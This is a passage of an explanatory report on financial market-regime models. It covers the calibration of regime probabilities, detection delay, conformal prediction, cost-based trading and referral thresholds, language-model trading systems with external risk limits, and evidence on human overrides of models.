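| Method | Bear weeks caught, of 141 | False alarms | Bear calls that were right | All weeks right |
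|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "bull" | 0 | 0 | none made | 82.8% |
| One-year moving average | 73 | 81 | 47% | 81.8% |
| Plain Markov-switching model | 107 | 142 | 43% | 78.5% |
| Most accurate of the 30 combinations | 101 | 87 | 54% | 84.5% |

Every bear call by the plain model had a stated probability above 50%, so more than half of them should have been right, but only 43% were. The most accurate combination reached only 54%, while a calibrated model that often gave probabilities of 80% or 90% would have done much better. The headline accuracy in the last column can mislead, because a program that never forecast a bear market would have scored higher than the plain model.

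Some of the shortfall reflects a difference in definitions, because Markov-switching models respond to volatility as well as to direction. In Kole and van Dijk's study, they classed the volatile price rises of 1997 to 2000 as bearish and some slow declines in the 1950s as bullish. Some of the 142 false alarms may have been turbulent weeks in a rising market. A reading of "60% bear" would still mislead an investor who took it to mean that a fall of 10% or more was probably under way.

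The plain model's probabilities were poorly calibrated but still ranked weeks well. For a randomly chosen bear week and bull week, the bear week had the higher stated bear probability about 83% of the time. Moving into short-term government bonds after each bear call would have reduced the largest loss from a peak to 15%, compared with 55% for holding shares. The annual return after trading costs would have been almost the same (8.6% against 8.9%).

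Kole and van Dijk covered a longer period, using S&P 500 data from 1955 to 2010. They made weekly forecasts from June 1983 and re-estimated once a year. Since they couldn't observe the market's true state, they compared methods by how much a risk-averse investor would pay to switch from one to another. Simple rules based on peaks and troughs were better than Markov-switching models at dating past markets but worse at forecasting, and the investor would have paid about 0.3% to switch from the rules to a Markov-switching model. The rules confirm a turning point only after a large price change or a fixed wait, and sometimes more than half of a bear market had passed before their forecasts reflected it. A firm that picks its model by how well it labels past markets may therefore pick the wrong one for live use.

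### Where false confidence comes from

The filter's arithmetic is exact, so a wrong confidence level must come from what goes into it. One possible source of error is the bell curve, because actual returns have more extreme days than it predicts. Suppose the market has been calm for a while and the probability of turbulence in the fund's model has settled at 2%. A single move of about 2.5% in either direction lifts that probability above 50%. If calm returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8%, such a move occurs on about one calm day in 545. If they instead follow a Student's t distribution with the same standard deviation and four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, it occurs on one day in 86. The model would then raise this kind of false alarm about six times as often as its assumptions imply.

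*Scale or speed?* includes simulations in which the true regime is known, so a model's errors can be measured directly. When the three simulated regimes differed in how high volatility was, a hidden Markov model identified the current one with 72% balanced accuracy. When they differed in how fast volatility changed but not in its average level, balanced accuracy dropped to 34%, barely better than guessing. The model gave a probability for each regime in both cases.

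The filter also treats its estimated settings as if they were known exactly, so its stated confidence leaves out any uncertainty about them. For the fund, a small change to one setting lowered the stated confidence from 70% to 36%. An analyst who found both versions equally plausible might reasonably report about 53%, the average of the two, but the standard calculation uses only the best estimate of the setting.

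Re-estimation can even change what the states are. Kole and van Dijk's three-state model had one bullish and two bearish states when they fitted it to the full record, but when they refitted it year by year, it had two bullish states until 2009. *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026), a study that includes Indonesian shares and bonds, gold and bitcoin, estimated its regimes step by step and recorded 26 switches in 56 months. Each regime lasted about two months on average, which seems too short for a lasting market condition.

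Markets also change in ways that none of the model's states cover. Suppose ordinary volatility rose permanently from 0.8% to 1.2% a day, perhaps because of new trading technology. Moves large enough to count as evidence of turbulence in the fund's model would then occur on 29% of calm days, up from 12%. A reliability table built from the old period would not show this change until enough new days had been added.

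The other two sources are in the testing. One is the use of smoothed probabilities in backtests. *ASRI* sensibly uses them to describe past crises and tests detection only with information available on each date. It recommends filtered probabilities for live use, but with thresholds set on the smoothed history. Those thresholds are worth checking, because one that separates smoothed probabilities cleanly may work less well on filtered ones.

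Selection is harder to see because each test can be sound. If a firm tests 20 worthless models and each has a 5% chance of passing, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Haase and Neuenkirch's most accurate combination was the best of 30, and nobody could have known in 2004 which one it would be. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, list repeated selection among the main reasons why historical results don't hold up later, along with the use of data that wasn't available at the time. They cite a case in which correcting a look-ahead error eliminated a celebrated strategy's excess return. They also warn against dismissing all historical results. One replication project found that most of 452 published predictors of share returns failed the usual significance test, while another reproduced almost all of 319. The two projects used different definitions,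 samples and thresholds.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Even a model with the right settings needs time to recognise a change. Take the fund's model at 2% and suppose that the market turns turbulent and moves by 1.6% every day, a fairly typical size for that state. The probability of turbulence then rises as follows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
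| Probability | 7% | 16% | 29% | 44% | 60% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 91% |

A fund that acts when the probability passes 50% waits five days, and one that acts above 80% waits seven. The higher threshold delays action but produces fewer false alarms. Under the model's own bell curve, a single extreme day in a calm market pushes the probability above 50% about once in two years and above 80% about once in 12 years. The better choice depends on whether the two-day delay or the extra false alarms would cost the fund more.

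A better model might improve both sides of this trade-off, but better identification of regimes doesn't guarantee it. *Scale or speed?* tested several classifiers with added path signatures, which are numbers that capture the order of recent returns as well as their size. The signatures improved the identification of simulated regimes, but at one false alarm per 1,000 observations, none of the additions clearly raised the chance of detecting a switch. The improvement came mainly in regimes that were already well established. The combination the study examined most closely showed no clear gain in the first 25 observations after a switch, when a trader would need it most.

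Haase and Neuenkirch's best models detected market turns with uneven delays. They identified the start and end of the 2007–2009 financial crisis one week late. In 2020 they detected the crash by the end of February but did not signal a return to the market until mid-April, although the rule dates the low to 20 March.

Economic data add their own delay, because statistical agencies publish them late and then revise them. Chauvet and Piger (2005), in *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, built a data set of American employment, industrial production, sales and income without later revisions, and used it to simulate when two formal methods would have recognised each turning point. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* also reconstructs turning-point calls from data as first released, and re-estimates the model at each date. It finds that waiting for one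 more quarter of output figures, or one more month of the monthly indicators, reduces the risk of a wrong call.

### Language models and live trading

A language model's stated confidence doesn't come from a filter, so the only way to judge it is against a record of past forecasts. *PortBench* supplies part of such a record. It gave ten language models 50 questions each on its regime task, and they scored between 0.32 and 0.84 out of 1. Half of each score depends on the label and half on whether the model would raise, cut or hold each of six asset classes as a fixed table prescribes for that regime, so the scores are not hit rates. The "true" label also comes from a rule. A fall of more than 15% from the past year's peak counts as a crisis, two moving averages separate bull from bear markets, and anything else is sideways.

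The correct answer is "sideways" for more than 65% of the benchmark's regime questions and "bull" for 29%. If the 50 test questions had the same mix, a program that always chose "sideways" and the matching allocation would score about 0.7. The ten models also averaged 0.70, with most scoring slightly above that and two far below. These scores are weak evidence that the models can recognise regimes, at least as the benchmark defines them. On a separate task, forecasting whether a return would be positive, negative or roughly flat, no model got more than 52% right.

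PortBench does not collect confidence levels on the regime task, so it can't show whether a language model that states 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. It does show that good answers to questions are a poor guide to trading results. The models' ranking on the questions correlated slightly negatively (−0.32) with their ranking on a simulated portfolio task. After adjusting for risk, their portfolios beat an equal split across assets in 90% of cases during the market turmoil of 2015–16 and in none during the decline of 2022.

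All those portfolio results come from simulations on past prices, known as backtests. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 AI trading methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. They then moved 14 of the better ones to paper trading, which uses live prices and pretend money, from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Eight of the 14 were machine-learning methods that forecast returns. The other six used reinforcement learning, language models or agents.

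| Group | Median return, 2025 backtest | Median return, 2026 paper trading | Profitable in backtest | Profitable in paper trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (8) | 36.0% | −9.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Other methods (6) | −29.9% | 13.2% | 0 | 6 |

Poor execution can't explain the collapse in the machine-learning methods' returns, even though a simulated order always gets its price and a real one may not. Yu and colleagues also ran the backtest on the same months of 2026 as the paper trading, and these methods had a median return of −17.4%, worse than in paper trading. Most of the collapse must therefore come from the change of period. The market was different, and methods picked for last year's results tend to do worse afterward. Bitcoin lost 8% in 2025 and gained 30% during the paper-trading months, which probably helped the other group.

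Four methods then traded real money for four weeks. Only one made a profit, returning 3.7%, while holding bitcoin returned 11.6%. Such a small, short trial proves little about AI trading in general, but the study is a good reason to discount a confidence level supported only by a backtest.

A firm that wants to use a language model's probabilities has to build its own reliability table. It needs to save each forecast with the date, the exact event and the model version, and score it once the outcome is known. Forecasts about dates before the end of the model's training are unsafe for this purpose because, as Zhu and Cai note, language models can recall past financial facts in a way that looks like forecasting. Each new model version needs a new record, and a version may go out of use before its record includes a market crash.

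### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If events that a model gave an 80% chance have happened 55% of the time, the simplest way to recalibrate the model is to replace 80% with 55%. Analysts usually fit a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies instead, because frequencies from small groups of days are noisy. Replacing every stated probability in the invented table with its observed frequency lowers the Brier score from 0.168 to 0.157, but a fair test would need data that wasn't used to make the correction.

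*Scale or speed?* includes a forecast that assumes next month's volatility will stay in its current group, which amounts to 100% confidence. On a relative of the Brier score for ordered groups, where lower is better, that forecast scored 25.3. Replacing the 100% with historical frequencies of what came next lowered the score to 17.5 without changing the groups or any labels. The hidden Markov version scored 16.6, so counting past outcomes provided most of the improvement that the more sophisticated method did.

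Recalibration doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't help a model that ranks days badly. It would suit Haase and Neuenkirch's plain model, which ranked weeks well but gave probabilities that were too high. However, seven bear markets provide little data for fitting a recalibration curve.

Conformal prediction attaches a range, or a set of possible labels, to each forecast. Suppose the fund forecasts volatility for the next 20 days and has 99 past forecasts that it did not use to build the model. It sorts the misses by size, smallest first, and takes the 90th. If that miss is 7 percentage points and the new forecast is 18% a year, the range is 11% to 25%. The range will contain the actual value at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of returns and however bad the model, but a bad model will produce wide ranges.

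This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of old and new misses. Market data violate this condition. If the 99 misses come from a calm year and a crisis begins, the new miss will probably be larger than most of them, and the range will be too narrow. Overlapping 20-day periods also violate the condition.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all days. If 80% of days are calm and the range succeeds on 96% of them, it can fail on a third of the turbulent days and still reach 90% overall. Keeping separate lists of misses for calm and turbulent markets would help, but the range would then depend on labeling market conditions correctly, and the turbulent list would be short. *Conformal bandits* (2025) combines conformal rules with market-condition labels in a system that learns by trial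 which option to choose. A hidden Markov model with bull, neutral and bear states activates the regime-aware variants of those rules. The paper computes the states with the forward–backward algorithm, whose backward half uses later returns, so a live version could use only the forward half.

Other variants of conformal prediction widen the range after an outcome falls outside it and narrow the range after an outcome falls inside. Over a long period, this brings the share of outcomes inside the range back to the target, even if the market changes. The range widens only after a miss, though, so the first few ranges a risk manager receives in a crash would still be too narrow.

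## How does a label become a trade or a risk limit?

Even if the fund's "turbulent, 70%" is perfectly calibrated, the fund still has to decide what to do. The right action depends on what a mistake in either direction would cost and on whether anyone has time to check the case. To choose an action, the fund needs a more precise output than a label and a probability.

### What an output should specify

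This is how the fund might specify its output on the evening of the 2.4% fall, with invented dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event predicted | The standard deviation of the share index's daily returns will exceed 1.5% |
| Horizon | The next 20 trading days, 3 to 30 March 2026 |
| Data cut-off | Closing prices of 2 March 2026 |
| Confidence level | 55% |
| Validity period | Until the market closes on 3 March |
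| Permitted uses | Proposing to sell up to half the shares; not for buying, for other assets or for setting limits |
| If data are missing | Issue no probability, leave the position alone and alert the risk manager |
| Recipient | The portfolio manager, who approves, amends or refuses by 10:00 on 3 March; a named deputy if absent |

The confidence level is below 70% because it applies to the next 20 days, and a turbulent spell may end in that time. Simulating those days with the fund's model gives roughly 55%. From here on, "turbulence" means this event.

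For the data cut-off, Zhu and Cai recommend recording when each observation became available as well as when the event happened. January's unemployment figure, for example, may not come out until February. They also argue that human oversight must consist of an actual decision right and a response window, which is why the last row lists a person and a time.

An output can be out of date by the time someone acts on it. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent, run on a practice account, that watches positions and asks its operator to approve some of its orders. The approval links expire after 24 hours, and the screen shows both the price that triggered the order and the current price. Zhang and Li also report a failure that a list of fields should guard against. Four strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, so their stop-losses were never active, but every screen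 displayed them normally. The system now marks such strategies "not monitored".

A trading system can end up running entirely on its rules for missing data. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock-trading system in which language models assess news and the economy, and fixed fallback rules take over when a reply is unusable. Its practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but its largest loss from a peak was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund. The account ran on the fallback rules throughout, so its results don't show how well the language models perform.

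A fallback rule can also produce trades that nobody intended. *The Price of Thought* (2026) studies language models that score 100 assets. A model may abstain on an asset, which sets that asset's signal to zero. The system buys the ten highest-ranked assets and bets against the ten lowest. If abstentions leave fewer than 20 eligible assets, the system ranks all 100 and breaks ties by asset identifier. It could then trade an asset because of where its identifier falls in the list.

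### A threshold based on costs

Suppose the fund estimates that keeping all its shares would cost $4 million if turbulence follows. Selling half would cost $1 million in missed gains if the market stays calm. The right choice costs nothing in either case. With a probability of turbulence p, the expected costs in millions are

holding: 4 × p

cutting: 1 × (1 − p)

Cutting is cheaper when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same formula and credits it to a 2001 paper by Elkan.

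The fund should therefore sell even when it thinks turbulence is unlikely. A 50% threshold is right only if both mistakes cost the same, as they would if failing to sell cost only $1 million on average. The formula is simple, but the costs are hard to estimate. A $4 million loss on the $20 million of shares that the fund might have sold means a 20% fall in price, and turbulence can also come with rising prices.

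### When to refer the case to a person

Now suppose that the portfolio manager can review the case at an expected cost of $0.3 million, including the delay and the manager's own errors. Review costs less than holding when 4p is above 0.3, which means p is above 7.5%. It costs less than cutting when 1 − p is above 0.3, which means p is below 70%. Review is therefore worthwhile when p is between 7.5% and 70%, a range called the referral band.

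| Probability of turbulence | Cost of holding ($m) | Cost of cutting ($m) | Cost of review ($m) | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Hold |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Review |
| 55% | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Review |
| 70% | 2.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Cut or review |
| 75% | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Cut |

The choice of event affects who should decide. Selling automatically and asking the manager have the same expected cost at 70%, but at 55% the fund should ask the manager.

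Review is most valuable at 20%, where the two automatic choices each cost $0.8 million, so the fund should never pay more than that for a review. The band is lopsided because the two mistakes have different costs.

A fixed review cost is a simplification. Singh and colleagues split it into a fee and the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If the fee is $0.2 million and the manager gets 5% of cases wrong, whether the market turns out calm or turbulent, a review costs

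0.2 + 0.05 × (4p + 1 − p)

The band then runs from about 6.5% to 65%. The upper end moves more because a reviewer's mistake is expensive when turbulence is likely. Real reviewers may or may not be this accurate.

Singh and colleagues tested referral on 15 datasets, including some on loan defaults and card fraud but none on trading. They set the cost of a missed case at ten times that of a false alarm. Referral saved money as long as reviewers made mistakes in fewer than 18% of cases. But the lowest-cost method referred 72% of cases on average, which would be impractical on a busy desk.

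Reviewers can handle only so many cases. Singh and colleagues treat the cases as a queue, which keeps growing if new ones arrive faster than people can resolve them. Suppose a firm runs 40 portfolios and each review takes 15 minutes. Four referrals take one reviewer an hour, but a turbulent day could put all 40 portfolios in the band at once and create ten hours of work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the cost of referral vary with the reviewers' workload. If delays raise the fund's review cost to $0.6 million, the band shrinks to between 15% and 40%, and the 55% case is sold automatically. More cases are then likely to bypass review on turbulent days, when managers would most like to see them.

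### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

The referral band is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Chow's rule lets a classifier decline to answer when its best answer is too uncertain. If each type of mistake cost the fund $1 million and referring a case cost $0.3 million, the fund would refer every case with a probability between 30% and 70%.

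Unlike Chow's rule, learning to defer models what happens to a case after the classifier rejects it. The method estimates the expert's expected loss on each case, adds the fee for asking the expert, and refers the case only if the total is lower than the model's expected loss (*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, 2026). The expert may be a person or another model (*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, 2026).

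Suppose the fund's model gives 55% on two evenings, so cutting automatically would cost $0.45 million each time. On one evening, the market fell after news about a bank the manager knows well, and a review would cost $0.2 million in total. On the other, the fall has no visible cause, so the manager would do little better than guess, and a review would cost $0.5 million. If the fund assumes that every review costs $0.3 million, it sends both cases to the manager. With learning to defer, it sends only the bank case and sells automatically on the other evening.

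To do this, a firm needs a record of how well its reviewers handle different kinds of cases, but it sees their judgement only on the cases it refers to them. If no case above 70% reaches the manager, the fund can't learn whether the manager would have made better decisions there. Referring a few of those cases at random would provide that evidence, at a small expected loss.

Jia and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide when to call a language model. Their system scores the economy, rounds the score to one decimal place, and maps it to one of four levels that set the cash reserve. The language model's opinion can change the reserve only if it moves the score across a boundary between levels. They therefore tried calling the model only on days when the score calculated from numerical data alone was close to a boundary. These days accounted for far more of the changes in the portfolio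 than an equal number of days chosen by news events and market activity.

### When 75% really means 50%

The band relies on the model's calibration. When the model puts the probability of turbulence at 75%, cutting appears to cost $0.25 million, which is less than a review, so the system sells automatically. If turbulence follows such forecasts only half the time, cutting costs $0.5 million on average, which is $0.2 million more than a review, and the case should have gone to the manager.

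Of the two automatic choices, selling is still much better than holding, which would cost $2 million. But the overconfidence leads the fund to give the decision to the wrong party. The fund can fix this by recalibrating the probabilities before comparing them with the thresholds.

Not every rule needs this correction. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) distinguishes rules that use only the ranking of confidence levels from rules that use their size. "Trade the top 10% of signals" uses only the ranking, so lowering every confidence level without changing the order selects the same trades. Lowering them can change the result of "Trade above 70%" and of any rule that uses confidence to set the amount traded.

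### What a trader changes

For a trader, a label can affect the size of a position, the choice of strategy or the way an order is carried out. Singh and Rezaeimanesh studied size. They gave nine language models news about companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, and asked whether each share would rise or fall and how confident the model was. The position was proportional to

2 × confidence − 1

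with a minimum of zero. This is also the Kelly criterion, a classic formula for bet sizes, for a bet that pays even money. A confidence of 75% gives half the maximum size and 50% gives none. If a stated 75% really means 50%, the trader therefore takes a half-size position in a coin toss.

Each model's multiplier was chosen so that its portfolio would have a volatility of 5% a year on data from 2021. In 2022 and 2023, the portfolio of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a volatility between 11.7% and 13.8%, up to 2.8 times the intended level. Recalibrating models without resetting their multipliers cut average volatility from 9.8% to 3.3%. A developer who improves a model's probabilities can therefore change the size of every trade without altering the trading rule.

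Some systems set position size without using a confidence level. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two groups of agents. A slider fixed each agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to its capital, while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. An ordinary day's gain or loss therefore varied by about the same factor. The paper recommends adjusting leverage to recent volatility instead. If the fund were willing to lose $400,000 on an ordinary day's move, it could hold $40 million of shares at a daily volatility of 1% and $20 million at 2%. This rule leads to the same sale the model proposed, without a label. The label is useful only if it identifies the change earlier or more reliably than a plain measure of volatility.

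Labels can also select a strategy. Oliveira and colleagues turn regime forecasts into expected returns for each asset, then compare several ways of setting positions. One normally only buys assets but adds some bets on falling prices when the model forecasts a crisis with high confidence. Pillai and colleagues use a simpler system that can open a position in a share only while its label is bullish. It suspends or closes trades if the sentiment of news about the share drops below −0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1.

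A model can still influence the timing of a trade after the decision to trade is final. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) divides the time available for a large order into five-minute slots. A language model gives each slot one of five scores from −1 to +1, and the system turns the scores into quantities. Under the prompt, the model should give mostly zeros and report low confidence when the evidence is weak, which keeps the plan close to an even spread over the period. The model can shift trading from one slot to another but can't change the total.

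### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

A single threshold can cause expensive switching. Suppose the fund has no reviewer, its probability of turbulence stays close to 20%, and each sale or repurchase of $20 million of shares costs $0.1 million. The fund should now sell only if

4p > (1 − p) + 0.1

which means above 22%. Once it has sold, it should buy back only if

1 − p > 4p + 0.1

which means below 18%. Between the two, it should keep whatever position it has. If the probability on successive days is 21%, 19%, 21%, 18.5% and 23%, a single threshold of 20% triggers five trades costing $0.5 million. The separate thresholds trigger one.

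On the 21% days, the fund can wait because selling has an expected benefit of only $50,000, which is less than the cost of the trade. The calculation covers only one decision at a time, so a fund that expects to reverse its trades soon needs a wider gap.

The bitcoin strategy in *MadEvolve* (2026) applies the same idea to position sizes. It turns each forecast into two fee-adjusted targets, buys if the current position is below the lower one, sells if it is above the higher one, and otherwise does nothing. Jia and colleagues use ranks. Their system buys shares that enter the top ten by recent performance and, in a later version, keeps them until they leave the top fifteen. This avoids a trade every time a share moves between tenth and eleventh place, but it also keeps a share in steady decline in the portfolio longer.

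These rules also make positions depend on history. At 20%, one fund may hold all its shares and another only half, even though both use the same model and thresholds. Anyone checking the decision later needs to know both the previous position and that day's output.

### What a risk manager changes

A risk manager can respond to the same output by changing limits, collateral or stress scenarios, without an opinion on which shares to sell, and may use a different threshold. If the risk manager thinks being unprepared for turbulence would cost $9 million, perhaps because clients would withdraw their money, and a needless restriction would cost $1 million, the threshold is 10%. At a 15% probability of turbulence, the risk manager would restrict the fund, while a trader following the 20% threshold would not sell.

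A VaR limit already tightens when volatility rises. Under the bell-curve formula, the largest portfolio allowed is

V = limit ÷ (2.33 × σ)

With a VaR limit of $1.5 million, the largest position allowed is $64.4 million at a daily volatility of 1% and $32.2 million at 2%. A fund with $40 million of shares must sell $7.8 million when volatility doubles from 1% to 2%. If the risk manager also lowers the limit to $1 million because the label is "turbulent", the maximum falls to $21.5 million and the forced sale grows to $18.5 million. The same rise in volatility then counts twice, once in the VaR and once in the limit. This may be deliberate, but it is easy to do by accident when different people maintain the VaR model and the label.

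Forced sales can cause more forced sales if many firms follow similar rules. Suppose their combined selling raises volatility from 2% to 2.3%. With the limit still at $1.5 million, the fund's maximum position drops to $28 million and it must sell another $4.2 million, ignoring the fall in prices. Other funds must do the same. Limits that reduce each firm's own risk can therefore worsen market conditions when many firms apply them at once.

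Limiting positions in calm markets can reduce this problem. A fund that used its full allowance of $64.4 million would have to sell half of it when volatility doubled. With an additional flat cap of $45 million, it would have to sell only $12.8 million. The cap costs some profit in calm years. The risk manager can also give desks several days to comply, which reduces the pressure to sell at once but leaves the fund exposed for longer.

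Limits also benefit from separate thresholds for tightening and loosening, because a limit that changes every few days forces a desk to trade each time. *SwingGuard* (2026) describes a trading system whose risk controls can cut or close a position between daily strategy updates and then rebuild it in stages.

Margin is the collateral that a trader must post against a position. Suppose the fund has $6 million in cash and holds $40 million of futures, contracts whose value moves with share prices. At a margin rate of 10%, it must post $4 million. If the rate rises to 20%, it must post $8 million, so it has to find another $2 million or reduce the position to $30 million. When a broker or clearing house sets the rate, the fund can't override it and may have only hours to respond.

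A stress scenario measures the loss from a specified event, such as a 20% fall in share prices. The fund's $40 million of shares would lose $8 million in that fall, whether recent volatility was 1% or 2%. A limit on this loss therefore doesn't automatically tighten in a turbulent market or loosen in a calm one. The risk manager can use the label to decide which scenarios to run, for example by adding one in which the fund can't sell for a week.

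### Designs that restrict the model's output

Two designs from 2026 keep a model from controlling both the trade and its limits. Yu and colleagues use one for TradingAgents, a system in which several language-model roles discuss a cryptocurrency. The system's final output includes a rating of Buy, Overweight, Hold, Underweight or Sell. Ordinary code turns the rating into a position, capped at 15% of the account for each asset.

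| Rating | Share of the cap | Target position |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +100% | $150,000 |
| Overweight | +75% | $112,500 |
| Underweight | −75% | −$112,500 |
| Sell | −100% | −$150,000 |

The code then compares the target with the current position. If the account holds $50,000 of the asset and the rating is Overweight, the code buys $62,500 more, rounded down to a size the exchange permits.

This keeps the language model from choosing an enormous position, but it makes the table that converts ratings into positions an important investment decision. Someone who reads only the ratings could easily misjudge the risk. An analyst who rates a share "underweight" usually means that a portfolio should hold less of it than its benchmark does, but here the rating produces a bet against the asset at three-quarters of the maximum size. A change from Overweight to Underweight moves the position by $225,000,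 while one from Overweight to Buy moves it by only $37,500.

The logs can be misleading in a similar way. The prompt for two other language models in the study requires a stop-loss with every trade. The code records the proposed stop but doesn't send it to the exchange, so the stop doesn't protect the position.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of volatility control, restricts the language model further by letting it choose only between predefined rules. The chosen rule calculates the position, and the model never outputs a position size or leverage.

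The other design lets a model propose positions of any size but gives it no control over the limits. Zhu and Cai recommend separating a "decision plane", which estimates signals and target positions, from an "execution plane", which checks each order against fixed rules on price, size, leverage and the age of the data. A language model could propose $60 million of shares, but the execution plane would reject the order if the limit were $40 million. Similarly, Zhang and Li's agent can revise the reasoning and trading rules in its strategy files, but the code blocks any revision that would change the agent's authority to trade or switch a strategy on or off.

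In a prediction-market study also called *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), the system checks every order against five limits outside the model. The limits cover trade size, total exposure, exposure to a single event, the loss on a position and the portfolio's fall from its peak. The system also rejects orders that rely on outdated information and records the reason for each rejection.

To find out which component caused a result, a firm needs to record the model's proposal separately from the final position. *SwingGuard* records the model's proposal, the target after validation, the target after risk controls, and the position actually held. If the model proposes $20 million, validation reduces it to $15 million, and the risk controls reduce it to $10 million, a loss on the $10 million position should not count as a loss on the $20 million proposal. Without all four records, a firm could credit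 the model with good results that came from the firm's own limits.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that papers often describe risk controls like these but rarely test their effect separately. Limits on size also don't prevent bad trading within those limits. A model that alternated daily between Buy and Sell would trade $300,000 a day in the $1 million account without breaching the cap. At the 0.05% fee that Yu and colleagues used for futures, this would cost almost $55,000 a year, or 5.5% of the account. Zhang and Li's system limits the number of trades a day as well as the value of each order.

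## Do people improve results when they override a model?

An override is a decision to act against a model's output in a particular case, for example by keeping all $40 million of shares when the fund's model proposes to sell half. Investors disagree about whether overrides are a good idea. In a small survey by the investment bank Nomura (2010), 79% of the quantitative investors who answered thought human discretion had a place in their process. An article in The Hedge Fund Journal, a trade magazine, argues that people usually make a model's results worse when they intervene. Its evidence comes from an old test by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from questionnaire scores. A simple formula beat the best of them, and the psychologists still did worse than the formula when they could see its answers.

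### Three comparisons

Studies of people and models make three different comparisons, and it is easy to confuse them.

- **Person against model.** The manager and the model each make their own decisions, and the firm compares the results.
- **Person with model against each alone.** The manager sees the model's output before deciding. The firm compares the results with those of an unaided manager and an unaided model.
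- **Override against the model's choice.** The firm takes only the cases in which the manager rejected the model's proposal, and compares what happened with what would have happened if the fund had followed it.

The only way to measure whether overrides help is to compare their results with what the model's own choices would have produced. A manager can forecast worse than the model overall and still recognize when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 80 proposals out of 100, and the manager alone would be right on 65. If the manager overrides ten proposals and the model was wrong on seven of them, the fund makes 84 correct decisions (80 + 7 − 3). If the manager had picked the ten at random, the model would have been wrong on only about two of them, leaving 74 correct decisions.

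Overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the manager picks, assuming every mistake costs the same. The fund needs a higher success rate because refusing to sell saves $1 million if the market stays calm but loses $4 million if turbulence follows. Refusals therefore save money overall only if the market stays calm after more than 80% of them.

It is hard to tell whether overrides improve results because people choose which cases to override. Suppose a fund loses 0.4% on average when managers override the model's proposals and gains 0.2% when they accept them. The overrides still helped if managers intervened mostly on difficult days, when following the model would have lost 0.9% on average.

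If a loan officer turns down an applicant whom the model would have accepted, there is no repayment record, so the lender may never learn what the loan would have earned. A trading firm can calculate what a refused order would have earned from later prices, as long as the order was too small to move the market. But managers choose which decisions to override, so ten good overrides by one manager don't show that more overrides, or another manager's, would also help.

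### People against models

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared hedge funds run by rules with hedge funds run by people, using data on more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. A fund counted as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical", and as discretionary if it contained no such word. The returns below are after fees and above the short-term interest rate. They also leave out gains the funds could have made from well-known sources of return, such as a general rise in share prices. The last column is calculated from the other two.

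| Type of fund | Return per year | Volatility per year | Return ÷ volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds, which trade on broad economic trends, earned three times as much as discretionary ones but with twice the volatility. Systematic and discretionary equity funds earned almost the same returns. Harvey and colleagues conclude that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified, a modest claim that fits the figures. All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells such funds. AQR, which also sells systematic funds, found that systematic equity funds had generally done better than discretionary ones over the three years before its study, according to Northern Trust's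 *Trend Lightly* (2025).

We can learn little about overrides from these results, because a fund's description as systematic or discretionary doesn't show who made the final decision on a given day. The staff of a systematic fund may override its models during a crisis, and a discretionary manager may follow a model most of the time.

A randomised experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it assigns cases to people at random. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports one in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those of human underwriters. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complex ones. This result casts doubt on referral bands that send difficult cases to a person.

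### TrustTrade: people against language models

*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 students and faculty members at Harvard with trading agents built on language models. Both groups traded Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in a simulation of the first quarter of 2024. For each trading day, the human participants saw price history, company accounts, technical indicators, news and social-media sentiment in turn. At each stage they chose to buy, sell or hold, rated how reliable the information was, and wrote down their reasons.

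| Trader | Average return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, fully invested | about 30% | about 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, allowed to invest part of the money | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Two small models | under 4% | under 2.5% |

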